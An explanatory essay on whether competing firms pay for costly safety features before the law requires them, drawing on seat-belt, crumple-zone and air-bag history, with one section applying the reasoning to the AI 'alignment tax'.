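# Costly safety features in competitive industries, before and after they were required by law

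## What decides whether a firm pays for safety

Economists and lawyers have studied whether competing firms will make safer but more expensive products before the law requires it. They have looked at cars, aircraft, chemical plants and banks, and the answer varies a good deal. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives electronic stability control, which helps stop a car from skidding, as a case where firms moved early. A US rule was due to require it on new vehicles by 2012, and many already had it in 2009. In other cases firms waited for a mandate, a legal requirement that binds every competitor in a market. The closest measure we have of how much safety competition produces on its own is voluntary uptake, the share of firms or products that have a safety feature before any law requires it.

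People who study artificial intelligence ask the same question because several companies sell similar systems, and making a system safer can take extra money or time, or reduce its performance, while a less careful rival avoids these losses. They call this burden the alignment tax, or safety tax.

A firm considering a safety feature weighs whether buyers will pay extra for it, whether it will reduce what accidents cost the firm in lawsuits, recalls and lost sales, how much it adds to the cost of each product, and whether rivals will add it too. If they don't, the firm's product may end up more expensive than theirs.

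### What buyers pay for, and what they miss

If buyers knew every risk exactly, their willingness to pay would largely decide whether firms added safety features. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a $25 chainsaw guard that prevents $100 of accident losses. A buyer who understands this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard even if no law requires it.

Buyers respond to danger when they hear about it. Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US sales dropped from 74,000 cars in 1985 to under 23,000 in 1988 after reports that the cars accelerated by themselves, though they may have had no mechanical fault. Buyers sometimes reward safety too. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly because its planes carry a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground.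 But cases of buyers punishing danger are more numerous, and most of them show customers leaving after a disaster. These cases give firms a reason to fear bad publicity, but they are weaker evidence that customers will pay in advance to prevent an accident they have never heard of, which is roughly what Ford asked of them in its 1956 safety campaign.

Polinsky and Shavell also say the market response weakens when losses are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, delayed by years, or concealed. They expect buyers to know most about widely sold products, since newspapers and regulators watch those closely.

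The person a product hurts is often not the person who bought it, and better information would not fix that. Vehicle weight is a well-measured example. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, used police reports on more than ten million accidents in eight states to estimate that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50%, holding the weight of the struck vehicle constant. They found that neither rural roads nor aggressive drivers explained the result. According to their account in Access Magazine, the protection that extra weight gives a vehicle's own occupants is about equal to the harm it does to the people it hits. So buyers will pay for extra weight even though it brings about no overall gain in safety.

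Pedestrians are in a worse position because they have no part in the purchase. In one round of tests by Euro NCAP, the independent European crash-test programme, five cars earned the maximum five stars for protecting their occupants, but only two cars in the tests earned even three of the four stars available for protecting pedestrians (Mondaq, *Car Trouble*). Euro NCAP's chairman, Claes Tingvall, complained of a "lack of commitment and effort" by manufacturers (The Engineer, *Softer focus*). The European Union agreed a directive in 2003 that made pedestrian protection compulsory, according to a report by the British research company TRL. In the United States, regulators proposed a standard against pedestrians' head injuries in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

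### What accidents cost the firm

Lawsuits can put some pressure on firms to make products safer when buyers do not. Under American law, a manufacturer is liable if it chose a more dangerous design when a safer one was available at reasonable cost. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. Even if buyers do not understand what the shield is for and regulators overlook it, the prospect of losing in court could lead the manufacturer to fit it.

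Scholars disagree about how much liability adds to safety in practice. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of small aircraft, whose makers' liability and legal costs grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s. The researchers could not link any decline in the rate of fatal accidents to this increase. Zipursky and Goldberg answered that Polinsky and Shavell's article "comes nowhere near" to proving its case. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had never claimed that liability has no effect on safety. The aircraft studies fit their narrower claim better, because they compare a period of some liability with a period of much more, and a manufacturer may have already taken the worthwhile precautions under the milder regime.

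Both sides would probably accept that a firm seldom pays the whole cost of an accident. An article for the Cato Institute, which argues for making carmakers liable for all crashes, points out that medical and disability insurers or taxpayers pay much of the cost under present rules. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not the firm's customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they can't respond by buying less from it.

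### Two features on one car

Whether a firm pays for a safety feature depends partly on the feature's unit cost and on what rival firms do. In an invented example, several firms sell similar cars for $20,000, and each earns $1,000 of profit per car.

If a safety feature costs $20 per car and buyers value it at $30, a firm can add it, raise the price by $25 and earn $5 more on each car, while buyers also come out $5 ahead. Rivals then copy the feature, and competition pushes the price increase down towards $20. A firm that still leaves it out saves $20 per car but has to charge $30 less than its rivals, so it earns $10 less on each car. Most firms would therefore add the feature without a law, and a law would affect only those that were slow to adopt it.

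If a feature costs $400 and buyers value it at $250, a firm that adds it alone can raise its price by only $250 without losing customers to its rivals. It absorbs the other $150, and its profit per car falls from $1,000 to $850. If it raises its price by the full $400, its car looks $150 worse than its rivals' cars and it loses sales, so no firm adds the feature first.

A mandate removes the cheaper rival. Every firm's costs rise by $400, the price goes to about $20,400, and each firm again earns $1,000 on a car. Buyers still value the feature at only $250, however, so to them a new car has become a worse deal by $150, or 0.75% of the old price. Some of them will keep the car they have or buy a used one. Suppose that a 1% price rise loses the industry 1% of its sales, and that each firm was selling a million cars a year:

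| Who fits the $400 feature | Price | Profit per car | Cars a firm sells | The firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20,000 | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 million |
| One firm alone | $20,250 | $850 | 1,000,000 | $850 million |
| Every firm, by law | $20,400 | $1,000 | 992,500 | $992.5 million |

Going first costs a firm $150 million a year, while complying along with everybody else costs it $7.5 million. A firm that counts only profit would still prefer no rule, but it has much less reason to resist a rule than to avoid going first. Even without a law, the lone adopter would break even if the feature also saved it $150 a car in lawsuits and recalls. In general, a firm can afford to go first when v + a ≥ c, where v is what buyers will pay for the feature, a is what the feature saves the firm in accident costs, and c is the feature's unit cost.

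The example assumes that the whole $400 passes into the price, which is most plausible when every firm faces the same cost. If a large manufacturer can fit the feature for $300 and a small one needs $500, the mandate moves profit from the small firm to the large one, so the large firm will lobby for it and the small firm against it. The example also doesn't show that the mandate is a good idea. If the feature is worth only $250 to anybody, the law makes people pay $400 for it. But if buyers underrate their own danger, or if the feature also protects pedestrians, it may really be worth well over $400, and then the law corrects a mistake that no single firm could afford to correct.

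People arguing about such costs often misunderstand each other because some compare the cost with the car's price and others with the profit on it. The $400 is 2% of the price and 40% of the profit. The share of the price indicates how many buyers a mandate will drive away, which is usually few, while the share of the profit indicates how much a firm risks by adding the feature when its competitors don't. The $150 shortfall takes 15% of the profit here, but it would take three-quarters of the profit of a firm that earned only $200 a car. The thinner an industry's margins, the less safety its firms can be expected to provide voluntarily.

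### The alignment tax in the same terms

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides what AI developers give up for safety into lost performance, money and staff time spent on development, and delay before release. Lost performance is most like a unit cost, because the developer bears it at every use. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unsafe model, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. Development spending is closer to a one-off. The essay's rough guess is that turning GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, into the better-behaved InstructGPT took 5 to 20% of GPT-3's own development cost, and that this sum hardly depends on the size of the model. These models are several generations old, but a growing company can still spread a fixed cost over more customers, which it cannot do with a cost that recurs at every use.

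The essay suggests that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, since customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch to another. It concludes that companies in a very competitive market cannot sustain a large alignment tax unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. It cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though the essay notes that the products differed in other ways.

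Some alignment work resembles the $20 feature instead. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without its alignment training, because it did what they asked. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that training systems to obey the law could likewise be an "alignment subsidy" if it lowers the developer's risk of being sued (a in the inequality above). The harder cases are safeguards that protect people other than the customer. A model's refusal to help with a crime is worth little to the person who asked, much as a soft bonnet is worth little to the driver.

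Researchers who design AI safety methods have concluded that a method must place little burden on developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) recommends its own technique partly because it fits into existing training pipelines and only marginally affects a model's general abilities. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compared how techniques could fail and concluded that low-burden ones, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, share almost all their failure modes. Combining several of them therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Two high-burden approaches had the fewest failure modes, but the paper expects private laboratories to avoid them for fear of falling behind. Its comparison is tentative and based on reasoning about the methods, not on tests of them.

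*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes one expert who expects firms to release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable. According to another comment in the survey, developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public and regulatory backlash. Both can be true, because a backlash would hurt every developer, so each benefits from the others' caution and has only a partial incentive to be careful itself.

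### Four kinds of rule

A government can intervene in several ways, which differ in what it decides itself and what it leaves to the firm.

- An equipment mandate requires a product to carry a feature or pass a test. Example: seat belts in every new car.
- A use law requires people to use a feature that the product already has. Example: a state law that drivers must wear their belts.
- A management-system standard requires a firm to run certain safety procedures, without fixing the equipment or the result. Example: the 1992 US rule under which chemical plants must analyze what could go wrong in their processes.
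- A rule resting on the firm's own measurement sets a requirement and lets the firm calculate how much it must do. Example: capital rules that accept a bank's own statistical model of its risks.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain why a regulator would prescribe procedures. Where firms differ greatly and inspectors cannot easily observe the results, no single piece of equipment suits every firm and no test catches the failures, but firms know their own hazards best. The drawback, according to Coglianese and Lazer, is that nobody can say precisely what counts as good management.

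That drawback affects competition as well as safety. An inspector can see whether a car has belts, so an equipment mandate puts much the same burden on every manufacturer. But two chemical plants can both have a hazard analysis on file even if one has spent heavily on acting on it and the other has mostly just done the paperwork. When a firm measures its own risk, a lower estimate directly saves it money. The more careful firm may therefore still bear a cost that its rivals avoid, even with the law in force.

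## Seat belts as an optional extra, 1949 to 1956

Nash Motors, one of the smaller American carmakers, put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. When the company checked a year later, it found that owners had used only about 1,000 of them. In 1957 George Romney, then head of Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that buyers had wanted the belts taken out. Carmakers came to cite Nash as evidence that the public would not accept belts, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation.

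Nash's experience with seat belts tells us little about what buyers would pay for protection in a crash, because Nash sold the belts as part of its reclining seats, not as crash protection. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969), a master's thesis on car advertising, describes a billboard on which a grandmotherly woman slept in her seat with a belt holding her in place. Some owners never knew they had belts, and others could not find them under the seat. Nash removed the belts in 1950. Its experience does show that installing belts doesn't ensure that people will wear them.

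### The research Ford relied on

Ford had much better evidence when it took up belts six years later. Hugh DeHaven of Cornell University had studied why some people survive plane crashes and falls from great heights, and concluded that restraining the body sharply reduces injury. In 1953 his project began collecting detailed reports from police and doctors on car crashes in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina. The results, published in December 1954, showed that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, contrary to the common belief that a driver was better off being "thrown clear". The Cornell researchers recommended stronger door latches and seat belts.

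Ford's safety engineer, Alex Haynes, started the company's crash research in 1951. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars with belts to 81 without, matched by make, weight, year, type of accident and speed of impact, and found about 60% less injury in the cars with belts. The sample was small, and people who went to the trouble of getting belts in 1955 were probably unusual drivers. But the matching removes the most obvious objection, that careful drivers have milder crashes.

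Rival firms disagreed about the same research. Chrysler began selling belts through its dealers in April 1955, and Ford and Chrysler together gave Cornell $600,000 over three years. General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, refused to contribute. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired a trade association committee which concluded that recommending belts would be unethical until somebody proved that they did not cause injuries themselves. He cited experiments at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage and dropped it. An engineer who looked at these tests noted that the restraints were window-washers' belts tied across the dogs' stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the association never released it.

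### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

Robert McNamara, later US Secretary of Defense, took charge of the Ford Division in 1955 and persuaded a reluctant management to sell its 1956 cars partly on safety. One of his arguments was that the government would step in if the industry did not. He also needed something other than styling to advertise, because GM had substantially restyled the Chevrolet for 1956 while the Ford had hardly changed.

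Ford launched Lifeguard Design in September 1955 with a two-day forum near Detroit. By the company's own account, engineers there crashed one car into another with early test dummies inside (Ford 2021). TIME's *New Models* (1955) reported that Benson Ford, a member of the founding family, invited the rest of the industry to join a safety sales campaign.

Every 1956 Ford came with door latches that held in a crash, a steering wheel with a deep-set hub that gave way gradually under a driver's chest, and a rearview mirror backed with plastic to hold broken glass. Buyers paid extra for seat belts and for padding on the instrument panel and sun visors. The seat belts went across the lap only; Volvo's shoulder belt came later.

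Ronan explains why Ford did not make belts standard. A belt cost the manufacturer about $5, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million, for a device the company thought most buyers did not yet understand. The $25 per car was only about 1% of the price of a well-equipped Ford, which sold for $2,556 a year later, and two belts per car would have cost Ford only $15 million in total. But Ford would have had to pay for belts on every car it sold, whether or not the buyer valued them, while Chevrolet paid nothing.

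Sources disagree about what the customer paid. Ronan gives $25 for padding and belts together and $16 for padding alone, which leaves $9 for belts. *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's record of the sales brochure, also gives $9. According to the enthusiast site Curbside Classic, that was the price per seat. Elsewhere Ronan puts a pair for the front seat at about $30 installed. These figures are consistent if each belt cost $9 and the dealer charged Ford's usual $12 to install two. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that Ford sold belts at cost, or below cost as the company now says, unless the $5 left out some of the hardware or the dealer's share.

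Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside roughly $7 million of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures comparing photographs of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. In another promotion, a crane lifted a car off the ground by its seat belt on live television.

### Who ordered the belts

In November 1956 Ford published its first-year results and set them beside the first-year figures for earlier options:

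| Option | First offered | Share of Ford buyers who ordered it in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 models | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 models | about 14% (one in seven) |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ford concluded that the public would buy safety features. The comparison with automatic transmissions somewhat overstates the appeal of belts, since a transmission cost many times as much. Still, McNamara told a House subcommittee that demand had far exceeded expectations. Ford had needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, mostly for aircraft, and could not keep its dealers stocked.

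By another count, 11.2% of Ford's 1956 models had belts. Ronan reports both figures without reconciling them. Orders that Ford could not fill might explain the gap of about 45,000 cars, but this is a guess.

Across the industry, no more than 5 to 7% of buyers took belts. If the 11.2% figure is right, only about 3 to 6% of people who bought other makes did. Ford buyers therefore chose belts at least twice as often as buyers of other makes, most likely because Ford advertised belts and worked to put them in front of customers. However, roughly six Ford buyers in seven went without belts, even after the largest safety campaign any carmaker had run. Some may have wanted belts and failed to get them, but most apparently did not think them worth the price, and a firm whose customers feel that way loses money by fitting belts to every car.

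### Reasons not to buy a belt

Some of the reluctance reflected the difficulty of installing belts more than how much people valued their lives. Installing a pair took two to three hours. A mechanic had to drill through the floor of the car, fasten an eye bolt with a reinforcing plate, and avoid the fuel lines and exhaust. In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, the belt had to pass over sharp metal edges at the base of the seat that could cut through it unless the installer bent them out of the way.

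Many people also feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. In Cornell's data, fire occurred in 0.2% of accidents that caused injury and submersion in 0.3%, and a belt that kept the driver conscious improved the chance of escape. Other complaints were fair, such as that belts stained clothing. All 39 brands that Consumers Union, the product-testing organisation, tried in 1956 did so to some degree.

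In the same tests, two-thirds of the brands failed to meet minimum performance standards. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts that dealers sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. Buyers could not have known which belts were sound, because the industry had no agreed standard until November 1955, when the Society of Automotive Engineers published recommendations. A broader effort through the American Standards Association had collapsed after the carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, opposed it as premature. Meanwhile the number of belt manufacturers had grown from about eight to 125.

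Poor belts hurt the makers of good ones, because buyers who could not tell a belt that would hold from one that would tear had reason to pay less for either. A standard could have helped even if it had not required anyone to fit belts. Without one, buyers' rejection of belts in 1956 was a less reliable sign of what they wanted than it seemed.

### Whether safety cost Ford sales

Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, compared with 26.6% for the industry. Ronan uses these figures to argue that the campaign did not hurt Ford, and he reports that some Ford officials believed it had added about 200,000 car sales.

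Ford did less well against Chevrolet, its direct competitor. *The Outsider*, a profile of McNamara in Invention & Technology, reports that Chevrolet's lead over Ford grew from 67,000 cars in 1955 to 190,000 in 1956. In 1966, Ford's own market researchers put Chevrolet's gain at 2.8 percentage points of the market but still called the safety campaign a success by every measure. They argued that Ford had held its share against a restyled Chevrolet with a popular new V-8 engine, and noted that GM's Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac had together lost 2.7 points.

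Gringhuis found this unconvincing. He thought Chevrolet was the only fair comparison, since it matched Ford in price and prestige, and he suspected that people bought the 1956 Ford mostly out of familiarity. But the losses at Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac suggest that Chevrolet may have grown largely by taking customers from other GM cars, in which case Ford's talk of crashes was not driving its own customers away, though these totals cannot show how buyers switched between makes.

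Neither side can separate the campaign's effect from other events that year. Chevrolet's new styling and engine would have hurt Ford whatever it advertised, while some of Ford's sales came from a cheap-credit offer by Lee Iacocca, a young sales manager, who let customers buy a 1956 Ford for 20% down and $56 a month. The following year Ford regained its styling advantage, dropped the safety theme and outsold Chevrolet. Ford's researchers took this as further proof that the campaign had worked, but it fits at least as well with the view that styling decided which company sold more in both years.

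Surveys are weaker evidence still. Ford found that 55% of car owners knew about the safety features, and 14% of its 1956 buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. John Crawford, an advertising researcher, went to a 1956 car show to see what interested people. He told Gringhuis that visitors kicked tyres and admired the styling, and that he heard almost nothing about safety. But when interviewers in the lobby asked what mattered most about the new cars, visitors would pause and then mention the safety features. Orders for belts and padding are better evidence because those buyers paid for the features.

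### Why Ford stopped

GM began to pull ahead of Ford in late December 1955. In late January Ford's top management told its public relations staff to play down safety. Ford ran new advertisements without the safety theme in March, and by late summer it was advertising styling, horsepower and speed. It kept selling the safety equipment the next year but added nothing new.

Ronan also relays a more dramatic explanation, that GM executives objected that Ford was damaging the whole industry by reminding people of accidents, and pressed their case with former GM men who now held senior jobs at Ford. One GM executive allegedly telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 with the approval of GM's president. Ronan takes these details from the 1972 edition of *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader produced that edition after GM had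 hired a detective to look into his private life and he had sued the company.

The story is plausible, since TIME reported in 1955 that GM played down the dangers of driving and had been fitting safer latches to its cars since June without announcing it until reporters asked. But Ronan cites no document or participant confirming the calls. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, since a telephone call or a fall in Ford's competitive position in December could have led to a change of policy in January.

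Ford had reason enough to end its safety campaign without any pressure. It was paying to teach the public about crashes, and its rivals could benefit at little cost. By late autumn 1955 GM had reversed itself and offered belts as an option, and its advertisements that year praised the safety of its cars before moving on to horsepower. Ford's campaign had pushed the market leader into selling a device it had disparaged months before, which was a success for competition. But Ford now had little left to advertise that its competitors couldn't claim too.

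### "Safety doesn't sell"

Henry Ford II, the company's head, complained to a reporter that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." According to Invention & Technology, the industry concluded from the episode that safety doesn't sell, and nobody in it challenged that conclusion for decades.

Ronan's study tested this rule and rejected it. He was right that the industry's version was too strong: even on the lower count, more than 160,000 Ford buyers ordered belts, and the sales figures do not show that the campaign repelled customers. But his case has weak points. He relies on Nader, even for his quotations from Ford's press release and McNamara's testimony. He lists high cost among the barriers to belts, then writes that there were no significant cost barriers. He also estimates that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years, a figure based on the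 20,000 lives a year that Ford had expected to save if every vehicle had belts. Advertising seems unlikely to have put belts in every vehicle within ten years when only one Ford buyer in seven had ordered them, even before allowing for owners who, like Nash's, left their belts under the seat.

The figures support the narrower conclusion that a minority of buyers would pay for a belt if somebody explained it to them. These buyers were too few to make belts on every car profitable or to let a carmaker outsell a better-looking rival, and carmakers remembered only that there were too few. TIME's *The Belts Have Fastened* (1963) reported that Ford had given up promoting belts because the public did not respond, but did not mention the shortage McNamara had described. Around the time Congress passed the 1966 law that led to compulsory belts, TIME's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported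 that carmakers still cited the 1956 Ford as proof that speed, not safety, sells cars.

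## Volvo, Mercedes and other early adopters, from the 1950s

In 1956, while Ford was backing away from its safety campaign, the Swedish state power board, Vattenfall, began fitting seat belts to its own vehicles. Its staff travelled in about 15,000 vehicles, and travel accidents had risen sharply between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall's history of its belt, it first asked the manufacturers who supplied it to provide belts, but they showed little interest and argued that belts would frighten motorists by making cars seem dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed a belt themselves, testing their ideas by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Their belt was a single strap worn diagonally across the chest.

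Vattenfall bought seat belts for a different reason than Ford's customers did. Andréasson and Bäckström (2000) give the company's motive as occupational safety in *The seat belt*, a book that Vattenfall published. An employer with thousands of people on the road sees enough crashes to learn what they cost, whereas a private buyer may never have a serious crash.

Volvo changed its mind about seat belts the same year, partly by chance. Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised Vattenfall's vehicle safety group, knew Volvo's new head, Gunnar Engellau, and suggested them to him. Volvo offered the diagonal belt as an accessory from 1957 and soon made it standard on some models.

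### How Bohlin's belt works

A lap belt holds the hips but lets the chest and head swing forward into the steering wheel. A diagonal belt holds the chest, but Volvo found that it did not reliably keep people in the car when a door burst open. Some designers had already combined the two straps. According to Nils Bohlin's patent, *Safety belt*, the usual combinations pressed down on the spine and passed much of the load on the chest strap to the backrest, which could bend forward even in a low-speed crash.

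Bohlin had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him. He anchored his belt to the car's body instead of the seat, so the frame takes the load. One continuous strap runs from a mounting behind the shoulder, across the chest, and through a hoop at a low buckle beside the opposite hip. It then crosses the hips to a floor mounting on the side where it started. The low buckle keeps the lap part over the pelvis, where the body is strong, and stops it riding up into the abdomen. The driver can fasten the belt with one hand.

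Bohlin's three-point belt was not an entirely new idea. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office's examiners hesitated over the patent because another three-point belt already existed. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* calls Bohlin's design a demonstration of "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation".

Volvo applied for the Swedish patent on the three-point belt in August 1958. The belt became standard in the front seats in Sweden and some other markets in 1959, and in the United States in 1963 (Bohlin, 1977, *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*). Nash had fitted belts as standard in 1949, although Volvo has claimed to be the first carmaker to do so.

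### What the 28,000 crashes showed

Bohlin (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, compared belted and unbelted occupants. Unbelted occupants died in crashes at all speeds, while no belted occupant died in a crash below 60 mph. On average, the belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury.

*Value of Belts*, a 1968 newspaper report, gives some of the underlying numbers. Of the 42,813 people in the crashes, 2,445 died or were injured, 360 of them belted and 2,085 unbelted. Bohlin found that people used only 26% of the available belts. If 26% of the 42,813 people wore belts, about 3.2% of the belted and 6.6% of the unbelted died or were injured, so belts roughly halved the risk.

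The data came from Volvo's five-year guarantee on its cars. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) describes how, when an owner brought in a damaged car for repair, a Volvo employee at the dealer filled out a questionnaire and interviewed the customer. Few researchers could have matched the size of this sample, in which the car and belt were nearly always the same. But the people collecting the data worked for the company that sold the belt, and, as in Ford's 1955 comparison, belt wearers were probably not typical drivers; they tended to be older, for example.

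Volvo's later estimates of the reduction in injuries were lower, at 32% in a 1973 study of about 1,500 crashes and 24% in a study of about 5,000 crashes from 1974 to 1976. Bohlin thought they fell partly because the newer studies included every bruise, which customers had often not reported in 1967. The latest estimate for serious injuries was a 68% reduction.

None of this established that three-point belts were better than two-point belts. A British report of the time found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts, and in 1976 the Dutch road safety institute found no difference worth acting on between three-point and lap belts. Bohlin objected that the Dutch study had too few serious injuries to reveal a difference, and that it grouped good three-point belts with bad ones. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that three-point belts were better.

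### Whether Volvo gave the patent away

Volvo's two successor companies both describe the patent as a gift. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* calls it an "open patent", and another of its anniversary releases says Volvo made it available to all carmakers "immediately". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a university profile, puts the decision later, around 1963, once all Volvos had front belts. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the best-known quotation, that the belt had more value as a free life-saving tool, to a 2013 British article. It still judged the story well documented, though the documents it cites are recent press articles and a 2009 Volvo release.

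There is little evidence from closer to the time that Volvo offered a free licence. The US patent names Volvo as owner and doesn't mention licences, but patents normally don't. Bohlin's 1977 review doesn't mention a free licence either, though it would have been a natural place to do so. He wrote that other manufacturers had adopted some of the belt's features "partly due to regulations". He also complained that most three-point harnesses sold in the 1960s had unacceptable faults, which is odd if their makers were free to copy his and wanted to. Ford patented its own safety harness in 1966.

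None of these accounts mentions Volvo charging a royalty or suing anybody, so the story may well be true in substance. Confirming the word "immediately" would require a letter or licence from around 1960.

### Mercedes' crumple zone and air bag

Until the 1950s, engineers generally tried to make cars safe by making them as rigid as possible. Béla Barényi, an engineer at Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, proposed a stiff passenger cabin between a front and a rear that would crumple in a crash. Daimler-Benz applied for the patent in 1951 and first used the idea in a production car, the W 111, in 1959, according to a poster by the German patent office, DPMA (2017).

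The crumple zone works by lengthening the distance over which the cabin stops. Average deceleration is v²/2d, where v is the impact speed and d the stopping distance. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops within 25 cm slows at about 39 times the acceleration of gravity. If the front crushes by 50 cm, the figure falls to about 20. Only a belted occupant gets the full benefit, because an unbelted driver keeps moving until he hits the steering wheel.

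Mercedes began working on air bags in 1966. Clark (2011), in *Mercedes-Benz Safety*, writes that American plans to require automatic crash protection in all cars from 1969 gave the research more impetus. Mercedes continued even though those plans were repeatedly delayed. The work took about 250 crash tests and more than 2,500 sled tests, according to LACar's *40 Years Ago* (2020).

Mercedes began offering a driver's air bag in December 1980 (Reidelbach 1985, *The Daimler-Benz Supplemental Restraint System*). It came in a package with a device that tightened the front passenger's belt in a crash. The package cost DM 1,525.50, about 2.5% of the DM 61,505.90 price of a 500 SEL, the top S-Class model. In the first year 2,636 S-Class customers bought it. Clark calls this the start of a resounding success, but he doesn't say how many S-Class cars Mercedes sold that year, so we cannot tell what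 share of buyers chose the package. Those orders brought in about DM 4 million, which seems unlikely to have covered fourteen years of development.

### Why these firms and not the largest

The two companies moved at very different speeds depending on the feature:

| Feature | First sold | Standard on all the firm's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's three-point belt (front seats) | 1959 | 1963 |
| Mercedes' crumple zone | 1959 | 1963 |
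| Mercedes' driver air bag | 1980 | 1992 |

Wealthy customers help explain the early adoption of the air bag, which Mercedes first offered on its most expensive cars. They do not explain why a firm makes a feature standard, since Mercedes charged its wealthiest customers extra for the air bag for years. In Britain it was still a £1,227 option on a £46,200 coupé in 1989, according to a price list reproduced by the dealer The SL Shop. By then Mercedes had made the driver's air bag standard in the United States, where federal rules were coming in. Wealth explains the seat belt even less, since Americans were richer than Swedes in the 1950s but bought far fewer belts.

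In the early 1950s Swedish engineers could not interest carmakers in a seat belt, so Volvo's reputation for safety came too late to explain why it adopted the belt. The reputation may explain why Volvo kept fitting belts in the mid-1960s, when only 25 to 30% of people in the front seats of its cars wore them. Nash had given up after a year. Despite its reputation, Volvo was not first with the air bag. In the mid-1970s it built about 100 cars with air bags and put most of them on American roads. Six had accidents, and the bags went off in one. Bohlin concluded that Volvo needed much more experience before deciding about air bags.

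In-house research only partly explains early adoption, because at Volvo and Mercedes-Benz it mostly confirmed decisions already made and helped to persuade others. Volvo began its systematic crash investigations in 1958, after it had started selling belts, and applied for Bohlin's patent that August, so Bohlin can have had only a few months of data. The large study came eight years after his belt went into production. Mercedes-Benz began systematic crash tests in September 1959, according to its account of 60 years of crash testing, eight years after Barényi's patent. The air bag is the exception, because nobody could have sold one without years of work on sensors and gas generators.

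Demand from home customers best explains Volvo's adoption of the seat belt. Vattenfall, a large buyer in a small market, produced a tested belt at its own expense before Volvo spent much. General Motors had no customer of similar importance asking for one. Mercedes was influenced by planned foreign rules, which encouraged it to spend money on air bags that it could not recover when the plans were delayed. With that money already spent, by 1980 Mercedes only had to consider whether an air bag would cover the cost of its parts and assembly, and it could charge buyers of the option enough to do so.

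Volvo's early adoption also depended partly on who ran the company. Engellau listened to Lindgren, a surgeon he knew, about belts. In 1970 he made head restraints standard after his wife, a physiotherapist, kept meeting patients with whiplash, according to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*. Stories that a company tells about its leaders deserve some suspicion, but Vattenfall, which had no reason to flatter Volvo, also credits the conversation with Lindgren.

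### How fast rivals followed, and who gained

Rivals in Sweden followed within a few years. By 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars there had seat belts, according to DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. None of these histories mentions a Swedish law requiring belts that early. Most of those cars had the simpler diagonal belt, which remained the standard type in Sweden until the mid-1960s. West Germany, which had several larger carmakers, did not require belts in new cars until 1974.

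It is less clear when Mercedes' rivals adopted air bags. Clark writes that other brands followed "immediately", and LACar that they did so quickly, but neither names a brand or a year. Mercedes did not fit a driver's air bag in every car until 1992, so it is very unlikely that its rivals quickly made them standard.

No good study shows whether Volvo or Mercedes gained sales by adopting safety features early. Both companies prospered, but they also sold cars that people liked for other reasons, as Chevrolet did in 1956.

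### Volvo's lidar

Volvo has a reputation for safety, but it recently dropped an expensive safety feature from its flagship electric car, the EX90. The car came with lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distances with laser light, as standard equipment. Volvo had said that lidar could help reduce serious accidents by up to 20%. In 2025 it made the sensor optional, and in November of that year it removed it from the 2026 models.

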